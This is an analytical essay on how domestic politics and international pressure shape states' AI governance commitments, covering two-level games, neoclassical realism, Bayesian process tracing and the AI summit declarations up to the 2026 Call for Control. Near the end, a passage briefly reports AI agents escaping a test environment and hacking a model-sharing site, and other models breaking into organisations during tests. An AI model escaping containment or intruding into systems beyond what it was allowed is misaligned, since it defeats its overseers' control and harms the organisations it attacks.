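These domestic actors usually press a government at the same time as foreign governments do. Putnam described such situations as two-level games, in which negotiators bargain with each other internationally and must each then win approval at home. He called this approval "ratification" even when nobody votes, since an agency that refuses to carry out an agreement has in effect rejected it. Ratification does not require democracy either. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty.

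Putnam defined a country's win-set as all the agreements that would win approval there. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose one country has the leading AI developers and another has a skilled testing institute. They are negotiating how many days the institute may examine each new model before release. The firms and security agencies in the developers' country will accept up to 30 days. Parliament in the testers' country won't pay for the work if the institute gets fewer than 14. The table shows how the possible deals change, assuming the negotiators settle on the midpoint of the range both sides accept.

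| Situation | Most the developers' country accepts | Least the testers' country accepts | Possible deals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks begin | 30 days | 14 days | 14 to 30 | 22 days |
| A legislative committee gains a veto in the developers' country | 20 days | 14 days | 14 to 20 | 17 days |
| A more sceptical government takes office there | 10 days | 14 days | None | No deal |
| An accident makes parliament in the testers' country more anxious for a deal | 10 days | 7 days | 7 to 10 | 8.5 days |

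The committee's veto improves the deal for the developers' country, because its negotiators can truthfully say that the committee would reject 22 days. The new government's position goes further than the committee's and makes a deal impossible, although the balance of power between the countries hasn't changed. The accident makes a deal possible again because the testers' country now has more to lose if the talks fail.

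Putnam expected people to be harder to satisfy when they would lose little from a failed negotiation. He therefore expected self-sufficient countries like the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. A structural theorist would predict much the same of a powerful state, but in Putnam's account, a country's dependence on others affects its policy by changing what people at home will approve.

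Negotiators can also misjudge what people at home will accept. If they sign for 22 days and the committee insists on 20, the developers' country can't keep its promise. Putnam called this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from deliberate cheating. Chips that report how their owners use them might expose cheating, but they wouldn't help when a legislature refuses its consent. Other states can find it hard to tell involuntary defection from cheating, because a government that has changed its mind may blame its legislature. A new president who withdraws from a predecessor's agreement fits neither description well, because the promise fails for domestic political reasons even though the president could have kept it.

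Domestic division sometimes makes international agreement easier. Suppose 45% of legislators would accept only a limit on military AI, 45% would accept only joint testing, and 10% would accept either. Each deal would have 55% support, so the government could conclude whichever one its partner prefers. If instead 90% would accept only the military limit and 10% would accept either, joint testing would have only 10% support and could not be approved.

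Putnam's main case was the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany promised extra spending and tax cuts worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices. Putnam found that an influential minority within each government already wanted what foreigners were demanding and probably couldn't have got it without the summit. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant but privately favoured the policy. Japanese officials disagreed about why their government had agreed. One in the finance ministry put it down to 70% foreign pressure and 30% internal politics, while one in the trade ministry guessed fifty-fifty. An AI agreement could work the same way, with a safety institute or a worried minister quietly welcoming foreign demands. Anyone who saw only the public negotiation would overestimate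 how much the foreign pressure mattered.

### Neoclassical realism, from pressure to policy

Putnam wanted to explain domestic and international politics together without ranking them, while neoclassical realists put international pressure first. Rose named neoclassical realism in a review of books on how great powers had reacted to gaining or losing strength.

Governments turn international pressure into policy by perceiving it, deciding how to respond and mobilising resources. Suppose a rival's new model proves much better than earlier ones at breaking into computer networks, which puts pressure on several governments at once. One has a testing institute that recognises the danger within days, while another hears of it months later and doubts the reports. When they decide to act, their options include restricting the rival's access to chips, strengthening their own defences or proposing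 a joint limit. Rose compared the international system's influence to shortening a menu without choosing the dish. Each government must then mobilise money, staff and the cooperation of firms. One can order its developers to help, while the other has to persuade them. Both may end up with tighter security policies, but at different times and in different forms.

Historical research supports the middle steps. In Rose's account, Aaron Friedberg found that British officials reacted haphazardly to their country's relative decline around 1900 and sometimes concealed serious weaknesses. Fareed Zakaria argued in *From Wealth to Power* (1998) that the United States grew rich after its Civil War but expanded little abroad until its federal government was strong enough to use that wealth. Thomas Christensen argued in *Useful Adversaries* (1996) that leaders may stir up a conflict to win public support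 for a costly strategy. A government that wanted money for data centres could have a similar reason to exaggerate a rival's progress in AI.

Ripsman, Taliaferro and Lobell, in *Neoclassical realist theory of international politics* (2016), claim that neoclassical realism is far more than an extension of Waltz's theory. They group domestic influences into leaders' images of the world, strategic culture (a country's lasting assumptions about the use of force), relations between state and society, and domestic institutions. They also want to explain how the combined responses of many states change international politics over time.

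### An application to military AI

*Algorithmic Bipolarity* (Şahin, 2026) uses neoclassical realism to examine why the United States and China organise military AI differently under similar pressure. Şahin defines this pressure as more intense competition over algorithms, growing quantities of data and faster military decisions. Şahin proposes that each country's regime type, relations between state and industry, strategic culture, leaders' perceptions and data laws shape how it responds. The paper compares the two countries' official strategies, defence policies, institutions and military practice.

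The United States and China both want faster decisions, autonomous systems and sensors that share information. Şahin attributes these shared aims to international pressure, but the two governments pursue them differently. The United States relies on a loose network of firms, universities and agencies, whereas China's party-state coordinates civilian and military work from the centre. Google, for example, left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone images, after its employees protested. Şahin describes Chinese technology companies as much more closely tied to the state's aims.

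The study gives a plausible account of how domestic institutions affect military AI, but two cases can't show which domestic filter matters. The United States and China differ on all of them, so regime type alone might explain the difference and data law might explain none of it. The study treats international pressure as similar in both cases, so the comparison can't show what would happen if that pressure changed. Şahin also counts the shared goals as evidence of international pressure and the different institutions as evidence of domestic filters, and says that the similarities strengthen the argument, so it isn't clear what pattern would have weakened it. Both countries have also recently created military bodies to coordinate data more centrally, which fits poorly with the contrast between the two systems.

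Şahin's study is about how states organise military AI, so it gives only indirect evidence about why they sign pledges. It suggests that centralised governments may find China's model more compatible, while countries with strong private sectors and research institutions may lean towards the American one. But compatibility doesn't determine whom a state joins, because Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration.

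### Could neoclassical realism be wrong?

In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999), Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik argued that realists who explain policy by beliefs or domestic institutions have borrowed other schools' theories and kept the realist name. Realism had been distinctive because it held that power matters whatever people believe. Once power, beliefs and institutions can all affect the outcome, hardly any outcome contradicts the theory. For example, if a government signs an AI pledge as its rival grows stronger, a neoclassical realist can attribute the decision to pressure from the rival, but could also have explained a refusal by pointing to leaders' beliefs or domestic institutions.

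In *On Systemic Paradigms and Domestic Politics* (2017), Kevin Narizny objected to explanations that put international pressure first. If domestic groups decide what a state wants, an explanation has to start with their aims, since the same international event may threaten one set of aims and help another. Moravcsik had already criticised explaining as much as possible by power and using domestic politics only to explain the rest. This method credits power with every case that both explanations fit.

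Defenders of the theory reply that it predicts when domestic factors should matter. Ripsman and his co-authors argue that governments respond more alike when a threat is clear and close, and that leaders' beliefs and domestic politics have more influence when it is vague or distant. It would count against this claim if similarly placed governments split along party lines over a danger that all of them could plainly see. Peter Feaver defended realism differently in a published exchange with Legro and Moravcsik in 2000, arguing that states may ignore the balance of power, but that those that do will suffer for it.

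The first reply is good in principle, but AI is a poor test of it. Because governments disagree about how large and how near the dangers are, neoclassical realists should expect domestic politics to matter a great deal, as should anyone with a purely domestic theory. The two theories can still differ over the direction of policy. On the neoclassical view, domestic politics may delay, weaken or distort a response to pressure. If a government moved against that pressure for years and lost no influence, that would count against the theory. But Rose's central prediction is about the long term, and three years of AI summits may be too few to refute it.

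### Where domestic politics begins and ends

Domestic politics is partly a product of international rivalry. Peter Gourevitch, in *The Second Image Reversed* (1978), argued that foreign threats and world markets help to shape a country's institutions and coalitions. "Second image" was Waltz's name for explanations based on the internal make-up of states. American chip controls, for instance, give Chinese chipmakers a protected market at home. Those firms have a reason to press for self-reliance, and they would still have it if Washington lifted the controls. If their lobbying led to a Chinese policy, the cause would be domestic, but the rivalry would have helped to make the lobby strong. An interest that existed before the rivalry intensified is therefore better evidence for a domestic explanation than one that the rivalry created.

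AI firms also operate in several countries. An American laboratory is a domestic actor in the United States, where it employs voters and lobbies officials, but a foreign supplier to the British government, which wants to test its models. If the laboratory refuses, Britain's weakness looks structural, because Britain has few developers of its own to turn to. Yet the refusal may come from the company's lawyers and have nothing to do with American power. If the US government had ordered it, one state would be using its position against another. Google DeepMind is harder to classify because it has its headquarters in London and an American parent company.

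Moravcsik draws no strict line between domestic and transnational society, so his theory can include such firms. A comparison with structural explanations is clearer if it starts with the state whose decision needs explaining. A firm's lobbying in Washington is part of a domestic explanation of American policy, but the same firm is a foreign influence on British policy unless it works through British employees, investors or officials.

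### Five domestic-level predictions

If domestic politics and leaders' perceptions drive what states do about AI, a state's commitments should change when its government, its leaders' beliefs or its coalitions change, even if its position relative to other states does not.

1. A leading state will change its view of limits on its own systems after a change of government, or when its leaders revise their estimate of the danger, whether or not a rival is catching up. Its controls on exports will contain exceptions that follow the interests of its firms and the relative strength of its departments.

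2. A challenger's position will depend on what its rulers fear and want at home, such as control over information or protection for favoured industries. It may accept limits while it is still behind if they serve those aims. It may also refuse foreign technology that would help it catch up if its own producers have enough influence.

3. Allies that face the same rival and depend equally on the leader will still make different commitments, according to their governing parties, industries and agencies. Some will change course after an election. Testing institutes with established working relations will try to keep cooperating when their leaders quarrel.

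4. Unaligned states will join the groupings that benefit the people their governments rely on, whether those are voters, officials or a ruling family's businesses. If they have to choose between the great powers, states with similar suppliers will make different choices, and a new government may reverse an old one's decision.

5. Some governments will refuse even pledges of low military value, because the wording offends their supporters or contradicts their party's beliefs. Some states able to build a useful weapon will nonetheless agree to give it up, if experts or voters oppose it strongly enough. Rivals will accept a strict military limit when leaders on both sides fear the same danger and can win approval at home, even if neither can check on the other very well.

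## What evidence could tell the two explanations apart?

Many decisions about AI fit both the structural and the domestic predictions. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Trump told reporters that the United States would not slow its AI work or open it up to China. CBS News quotes him putting the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". A structural theorist would say that the lead explains the refusal, since they expect a leading state to refuse limits. A domestic theorist could reply that Trump opposes international rules on AI and would have refused even with a smaller lead. His remarks can't show which explanation is right, because he had reason to make them in either case.

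Signatures on undemanding pledges don't help tell the two explanations apart either. According to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 did not mention frontier AI (the most capable systems), so a state with frontier developers could sign it without restricting them.

A refusal is usually the better evidence, but even a refusal may have little to do with AI. The US delegation stayed away from the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join a declaration that dealt partly with AI. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* attributes the decision partly to American concerns about the host nation and disagreements with the process. A researcher who counted it as the refusal of an AI commitment might be recording a dispute about something else.

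There are also few cases to study. Researchers can test predictions about a leading state and its challenger on only one country each, the United States and China. The dozens of other signatories add less evidence than the same number of independent cases would, because governments watch one another. If ten allies sign a text after Washington does, their choices may largely follow from its decision. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still listed robust data and a fresh look at the older theories among the tasks ahead for researchers.

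### What counts as a domestic explanation

James Fearon pointed out in *Domestic Politics, Foreign Policy, and Theories of International Relations* (1998) that what counts as a domestic explanation depends on how one defines a purely international explanation, and he set out two ways to define one.

On the narrower definition, an international explanation treats each state as a single rational actor that considers what other states will do. Domestic politics matters only when it leads a state to choose a worse policy than such an actor would. For example, chipmakers might persuade their government to license sales that strengthen a rival's army. On the wider definition, an international explanation also treats states as alike except in their relative power. Domestic politics then matters whenever some other difference, such as institutions, economic structure or leaders' goals, helps explain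 why states act differently.

Suppose a country gives up autonomous weapons because nearly all its citizens find them repugnant. That is a domestic explanation under the wider definition, because an equally powerful country with different citizens might have kept the weapons. It doesn't qualify under the narrower definition, since the country knows what it wants and pursues it sensibly.

The wider definition suits the dispute about AI better, because the two camps disagree about whether commitments would change if domestic politics changed while power stayed the same. It is also easier to apply, because the narrower definition requires judging which AI policy would be best for a country, and experts disagree about that. But almost any two states differ in something besides power, so a researcher using the wider definition has to show that the difference affected the decision.

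### Four comparisons

To tell the explanations apart, a researcher needs cases where one possible cause changed while the other stayed roughly the same, or where both stayed the same and only the pledge differed.

| Comparison | If relative position drives policy | If domestic politics drives policy |
|---|---|---|
| Same position, new government | The commitment survives the change of government | The commitment changes soon after the new government takes office |
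| Same government, new position | Policy changes as the gap with a rival opens or closes | Policy stays the same until leaders' beliefs or supporters change |
| Similar position, different politics | The states make similar commitments | The states make different commitments |
| Same state, pledges of different cost | The state refuses pledges that would weaken it against rivals and can sign the rest | The state refuses pledges that offend the government's supporters, even harmless ones |

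The **same position, new government** comparison works best for decisions made soon after a handover, before much else has changed. Even then, another possible cause can coincide with the handover. Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. If a country that faced the same rival but had no change of government also changed its policy at that time, the election becomes a weaker explanation.

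For **same government, new position**, a researcher has to measure a state's position without relying on what its leaders say about it, for example by its share of the world's AI chips or by how many months its models trail another country's on the same tests. Domestic politics can also shift while a government stays in office. The American midterm elections, for instance, fell between the September summit in Washington and the November meeting in Shenzhen. Some events change both causes at once. A rival's model that can break into computer networks alters the balance of power and may also persuade ministers for the first time that AI is dangerous.

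Middle powers offer the most cases for the **similar position, different politics** comparison. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) studies some of them as "technological swing states". No two countries have exactly the same position, so a researcher should decide in advance which features have to match, such as dependence on American chips, distance from China and the presence of frontier developers at home. Otherwise, a defender of the structural explanation could too easily explain away a contrary result by finding another difference in position. If Japan refused a pledge that South Korea signed, for example, they could attribute the difference to South Korea's border with North Korea.

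**Comparing more and less demanding pledges by the same state** holds both its international position and its government constant, if the pledges date from about the same time. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* sums up the American stance as yes to voluntary coordination and no to binding "global governance". Either explanation could account for this, because binding rules might weaken the United States against China and would also annoy Trump's supporters. The useful cases are pledges with only one of these drawbacks, such as a strategically harmless text with wording that the governing party dislikes, or a popular pledge to give up an effective weapon.

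Researchers therefore need to estimate separately how much a pledge would reduce the state's power and how much it would reduce the government's support at home. Chip controls, for example, can slow China down while reducing American firms' sales. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to set up "minimum guardrails" on AI. Both effects are harder to estimate for these guardrails, because they might require the United States to do a great deal or nothing new.

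### Tracing how a decision was made

The first three comparisons can show that commitments vary with power or with politics. To find out whether power or politics led to a commitment, political scientists use process tracing, in which they examine the steps of a single decision for evidence that favours one explanation over its rivals. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, stresses that this begins with careful description. For an AI pledge, a researcher would first establish who drafted it, who objected, and when.

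Suppose a government withdrew from a joint testing arrangement in June, and a structural theorist says it did so because a rival had caught up. This can be true only if officials knew about the rival's progress before they decided. If records show that they decided in March and heard about the rival's progress in May, the explanation fails. Collier calls this a hoop test. Passing it proves little, because officials may have known about the rival but acted for party reasons.

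Suppose minutes show a minister calling the arrangement useful but saying that party donors want it ended. That remark would be hard to explain unless domestic politics had influenced the decision. Looking for such a remark is a smoking-gun test. Failing to find one would weaken the domestic explanation only modestly, since ministers rarely say such things in minuted meetings. Collier also describes straw-in-the-wind evidence, which favors one explanation only slightly, and doubly decisive evidence, which confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. He warns against applying the categories rigidly.

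Even the minutes would not show that the rival's progress was irrelevant. In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepted Sherry Zaks's argument that competing explanations are not always mutually exclusive. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend rewriting them until they are. In the example, the explanations could be that the government withdrew mainly because of its position, mainly because of domestic politics, or about equally because of both. Neoclassical realists would have to state their version in advance, perhaps that the rival's progress made withdrawal likely and party politics determined its timing.

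Fairfield and Charman also object to testing an explanation against the claim that it is false. "Not structural" could mean lobbying by chipmakers, a minister's religious beliefs or a clerical mistake, and a document that is likely if one of these is the cause may be very unlikely if another is.

### Weighing a document

Fairfield and Charman see no need to sort tests into types. They ask instead how much more likely a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another, and then apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief. For the two explanations here, it reads:

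new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the domestic explanation is right ÷ probability of the evidence if the structural explanation is right)

Suppose a reader thinks the two explanations of the withdrawal are equally likely. A newspaper then publishes a memo in which the governing party's headquarters urged the government to withdraw. The reader thinks such a memo had a 60% chance of appearing if domestic politics drove the decision and a 30% chance if relative position did. The memo is twice as likely under the domestic explanation, so the odds move from even to two to one in favour of that explanation, and its probability rises from 50% to about 67%.

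A second reader who started at four to one for the structural explanation would end at two to one. The two readers agree on how much the memo should shift their odds, even though they still disagree about the cause.

Another memo of the same strength would raise the first reader's odds to four to one, or 80%, but only if it added new information. A second newspaper article that only repeated the first would leave the odds at two to one.

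Fairfield and Charman convert such ratios into decibels, the unit for the loudness of sound. Doubling the odds adds about 3 decibels, roughly the smallest change in loudness that people notice. They suggest treating evidence as decisive at 30 decibels, when it is a thousand times more likely under one explanation than the other. Reaching that level would take ten separate documents as strong as the memo, and hardly any AI decision since 2023 is likely to have left that many in public.

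The figures of 60% and 30% are invented, and Fairfield and Charman admit that any such numbers are quite arbitrary. They value the method partly because it shows where scholars disagree. Bennett (2022) reviews their later book in *A Seminal Achievement* and recommends it even to those who would rather use the logic informally. Informal use is probably better with AI, where most judgements can be no more precise than "about twice as likely".

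### What different sources can prove

Treaty texts and signature lists are the best evidence of what a state has promised, followed by official readouts, then leaked or anonymous accounts, then speeches. This ranking does not hold for evidence of why the state made the promise, because the official text of a pledge rarely contains the real reasons.

Texts and signature lists prove the wording, the date and who signed, but not whether the signatories intend to comply. Successive drafts would be more useful for finding motives, because they show which words negotiators removed during the talks. A record of who asked for each deletion would show what that government cared about enough to contest.

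A readout, a government's summary of a meeting, shows what that government wants people to think it agreed. NDTV's *Mismatch In US, China Statements After Xi-Trump Summit. A Breakdown* compared the two sides' accounts of their October 2025 meeting in Busan, South Korea. The White House said China would buy at least 12 million metric tons of soybeans that year and 25 million in each of the next three. The Chinese statement mentioned only a consensus on expanding agricultural trade. On rare earths, the White House claimed that China was in effect removing controls dating back to 2022, while Beijing referred only to measures it had announced that month.

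Matching readouts from both governments are much stronger evidence. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two governments agreed at the September summit to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November. China's Foreign Ministry reported both items too. We can therefore be fairly sure that the governments agreed to them, though we can't be sure why.

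Leaked and anonymous accounts are the best of the four for motives, because they may reveal what officials said in private, but they are easy to slant. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the evidence as "this source said this" rather than as the fact the source reports. They imagine a presidential adviser who says that a legislature passed a pension reform because of the president's appeals to the public. If the president's staff had bribed the legislators, the adviser might well say the same thing. Similarly, an official who says that another department gave in to the chip industry may want to weaken that department. A dated document is usually better evidence than a remark. Three newspapers that quote "officials" may all have spoken to the same person.

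Speeches show which reasons a leader thought an audience would accept. They are better evidence of the leader's own reasons when the leader risks something by giving them, as when a president tells AI executives directly that their models need limits. Trump risked nothing by giving his estimate of the American lead, so it is poor evidence of either the size of the lead or his reasons for refusing to slow down.

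None of these sources is a good substitute for a government's internal records. One of Collier's examples, Nina Tannenwald's study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons again after 1945, could draw on official documents, memoirs and biographies. British departments normally send their papers to the National Archives after 20 years, so most papers on the Bletchley summit should arrive around 2043. Americans can start requesting Biden's presidential records in January 2030, but secret ones may stay closed for much longer.

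Until the archives open, the absence of a document is very weak evidence. Suppose party pressure would leave a revealing memo in 80% of cases and a structural cause in 20%. If every archive were open and no memo turned up, the odds would shift by a factor of four towards the structural explanation. If only one such memo in twenty has become public, the chance of finding none is 96% under the domestic explanation and 99% under the structural one, so the odds barely change.

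The gaps in the evidence are also larger for China than for the United States. American officials talk to reporters, testify to Congress and publish memoirs, whereas accounts of arguments inside the Chinese leadership seldom become public. American decisions will therefore tend to look like products of domestic politics and Chinese ones like responses to structural pressures, even if domestic politics matters equally in both countries.

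## Who signed the AI summit declarations, and why did the United States and Britain refuse in Paris?

Four of the five main civilian declarations on AI since 2023 came from summits, and a group of leaders launched the fifth at the United Nations (UN) in September 2026. None is legally binding.

| Declaration | Who signed | Who stayed out | What the signatories said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, and the EU | No leading AI state | The most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and governments should identify the risks together |
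| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries, including the United States and Britain, and the EU | China | Safety, innovation and inclusivity belong together, and safety institutes should cooperate |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 states, including China, the EU and the African Union Commission | The United States and Britain | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable, and poorer countries should have more access to it |
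| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | No leading AI state | Countries should cooperate voluntarily on access, skills and trustworthy AI |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Leaders of 21 countries and the president of the European Commission, as of 22 September | The United States, China, Britain and France | Companies should have to test models before release, and UN members should explore a new international institution |

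CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, also counts 29 signatories for Bletchley and 11 for Seoul, both including the EU. In Seoul, ministers from a larger group of countries also agreed on a longer statement, but China did not sign it either. For Paris, CSIS counts 61 signatories, while the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60.

A country can be missing from a list of signatories without having refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey all signed at Bletchley but are not on the Canadian list for Paris. The news coverage was about the United States and Britain, which came to Paris and declined to sign.

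### What the Paris signatories agreed to

France changed the summits' purpose when it hosted the third. Britain had limited the Bletchley summit to 100 people from 30 countries and restricted the discussion to AI's dangers. President Emmanuel Macron invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries and called his meeting the AI Action Summit. According to CSIS, he also used it to announce more than €109 billion of investment in French AI.

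The Paris signatories agreed to widen access to AI, avoid concentrated markets and make AI "sustainable for people and the planet". They launched a platform for AI projects in the public interest and welcomed plans to study AI's effects on jobs and energy use. On safety, they praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", which chiefly means false or misleading content. They did not promise to test any models or to require companies to hand them over.

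Some safety campaigners thought the statement was too weak to sign. The Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, urged countries not to sign it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

A structural theorist would expect a leading state to reject limits on its own AI systems. The Paris statement contained no such limits, so the American refusal needs another explanation.

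### Why Washington refused

Vice President JD Vance addressed the summit on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. He warned that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Vance said that AI must stay free of ideological bias. He attacked European rules on privacy and online content, and complained about governments that stop adults from reading opinions that officials consider misinformation. He also told countries tempted by cheap, subsidised technology that they risked "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", apparently referring to China.

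CSIS says American officials also reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Financial Times reported that they objected to China's signature and to how the statement dealt with authoritarian uses of AI.

Several of these objections match passages in the statement. The signatories promised work on information integrity, supported a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI, and mentioned gender equality and linguistic diversity. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that some Republicans believe people who talk about AI safety are often promoting left-wing causes under another name. People who held that belief would have seen the Paris text as evidence for it.

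The objection to excessive regulation explains the American refusal less well, because the declaration imposed no regulations. Vance mainly criticized EU laws, which would apply to American companies in Europe whether or not the United States signed.

China's signature can't have been a sufficient reason either. The Biden administration signed beside China at Bletchley, and the Trump administration did the same in New Delhi a year after Paris. China's presence may have mattered more in February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's new model set off a 17% fall in Nvidia's share price. But Australia faced the same Chinese competitor and signed in Paris, under a government that had been in office since before Bletchley. A structural theorist could answer that Australia has no lead in AI to protect.

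That answer fits the American record poorly, because the United States was also ahead under Biden. Kraus recalls that Biden's officials introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which won support from 193 countries, including China. Trump's officials were in much the same international position but refused a text that would have required very little of them. The change of government explains the difference better than relative power does. Concern about relative position probably reinforced the decision, though, since Vance said the United States meant to keep its lead, and a leader has less use for UN bodies in which every state has a voice.

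### Did Britain follow the United States?

The British government said less about its reasons. According to CSIS, a spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address harder questions about national security. Downing Street also said it would sign only what was in the national interest, which could justify any decision.

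If we take these explanations at face value, the British and American complaints were nearly opposite. Vance thought governments worried too much about the dangers of AI, while British officials thought the statement neglected some of them. The British complaint is consistent with the country's earlier policy, which included hosting the first safety summit and setting up a government institute to test models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain as less cautious than the EU but more willing than the United States to address risks.

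Tasioulas, Cofone and Green suggest in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* that Britain refused to sign because it wanted to align itself with the United States and had long preferred lighter regulation than the EU's. Ritchie and colleagues confirm this preference, finding it in British policy papers from 2017 onwards, under several prime ministers. But it explains little about the refusal in Paris, because the declaration contained no regulation for Britain to avoid by not signing.

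A wish to align with the United States is a more plausible explanation for Britain's refusal. Chatham House, a London research institute, observes that the British government elected in 2024 had pledged to regulate AI but focused on attracting American investment and making the business environment more like that of the United States. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over AI companies, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. A country in that position might well avoid siding with the EU against a new American president. Within days of the summit, Britain also dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute.

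Britain's later decisions provide a rough test of whether it refused in Paris because the statement was weak on security. If that was the reason, it should also have refused in New Delhi, since that declaration did not mention frontier AI at all. Britain and the United States both signed it. The Call for Control should have suited Britain much better, because its signatories wanted compulsory testing and an institution that could help verify standards. But *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported on 22 September that Britain had not signed. The United States hadn't either.

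The two countries therefore made the same choice on all five texts. This favours the view that Britain took the American position into account, and it counts against the security explanation. The evidence is modest, though, because Britain organised the first summit and co-hosted the second, so only three of the five decisions are very informative, and two different prime ministers made those three.

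Dependence on the United States gave British ministers a reason to stay close to Washington, but it cannot fully explain their refusal either. Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea also rely on American technology and protection, and all of them signed in Paris, as did every member of the EU. Britain was outside the EU and was courting American investors, which may have made its ministers more willing to differ from their neighbours. Cabinet papers might show whether the ministers discussed the American position before they decided.

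### From safety to prosperity

Governments were already moving away from safety before the Paris summit, and they continued to do so afterwards. Kraus traces this change through statements by the G7, seven rich democracies including the United States and Britain. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that covered testing for biological threats, cybersecurity and the risk of models copying themselves. In 2024 the members gave risks and opportunities similar attention.

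At their 2025 summit in Alberta, Canada, G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". They promised to help small businesses adopt AI and to meet AI's demand for energy. They worried mainly about the strain on power grids and about some people missing out on the technology. They did not mention AI-powered biological threats or fraud with faked images and voices.

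A missing word is a crude measure, and several governments kept testing models together that year. But Kraus finds the same change elsewhere. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, AI companies pledged to limit AI's harm to elections. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and nobody tried to replace it at the 2025 conference. In 2025, NATO adopted a plan to bring in new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and its members accepted that moving this fast would carry some risk.

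Kraus considers the new American administration a major cause of this retreat. G7 statements need every member's agreement, so one government can remove language that the other six would have kept. The other leaders were worried about American tariffs and support for Ukraine, and may not have wanted to quarrel over AI as well. Tasioulas and colleagues saw a similar effect in the EU, which abandoned a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI after criticism from American businesses.

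The American election can't explain France's change of position on AI regulation, however. In 2022, France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. By late 2023, it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for such models. Macron was president throughout, and Trump's second term was more than a year away.

In the meantime, France had gained an AI company worth protecting. Mistral, a Paris start-up, raised €105 million in June 2023. Cédric O, one of its co-founders, had been Macron's minister for digital affairs and a founding member of his party. He warned that the costs of complying with the AI Act "could kill Mistral". This looks like industry pressure, and O's access to the president makes it more plausible that the pressure worked.

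International competition also mattered. In a joint paper, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation so that European companies could carry Europe's values into the "global race of AI". Macron had reason to want a French company to succeed because the leading ones were American. Chatham House sees a similar worry among middle powers, whose fear of losing access to the best technology has made them less willing to adopt strict rules.

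The order of events suggests that industry and competition started the retreat in Europe, and that the change of government in Washington then extended it to texts that needed American agreement. How much each contributed is uncertain. Companies that want lighter rules tend to warn about foreign competition, so an official who repeats the warning may be responding to foreign competitors or to the companies.

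### Why Canada and others returned to safety

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it calls on companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also calls on governments to agree common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify them and convene states when AI passes certain capability levels. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

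The leaders did not create the institution, define the capability levels or ask anyone to slow down. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a day later that 21 countries and the European Commission had endorsed the text. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) names 20 of the countries, including the two founders. Sixteen of those 20 had signed the Paris statement, so most of the governments calling for control in 2026 had accepted a text in 2025 with little about safety.

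The change of emphasis was especially clear in Canada. Prime Minister Mark Carney hosted the Alberta summit in June 2025 and signed the Call 15 months later. Three days before the launch, his minister Evan Solomon convened ministers from like-minded countries to discuss AI safety, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Canada had the same government and much the same international position both times.

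The evidence of danger had changed. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes the events of the preceding months. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had broken into other organisations during tests. In September, a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and several heads of AI companies called for slower development.

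Støre connected his decision to these warnings. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he says that if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products, the government would have stepped in. His explanation is better evidence of motive than most political speeches because he gave it five days before the launch, while still contacting other leaders. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave the more general reason that AI's risks cross borders and so need international safeguards.

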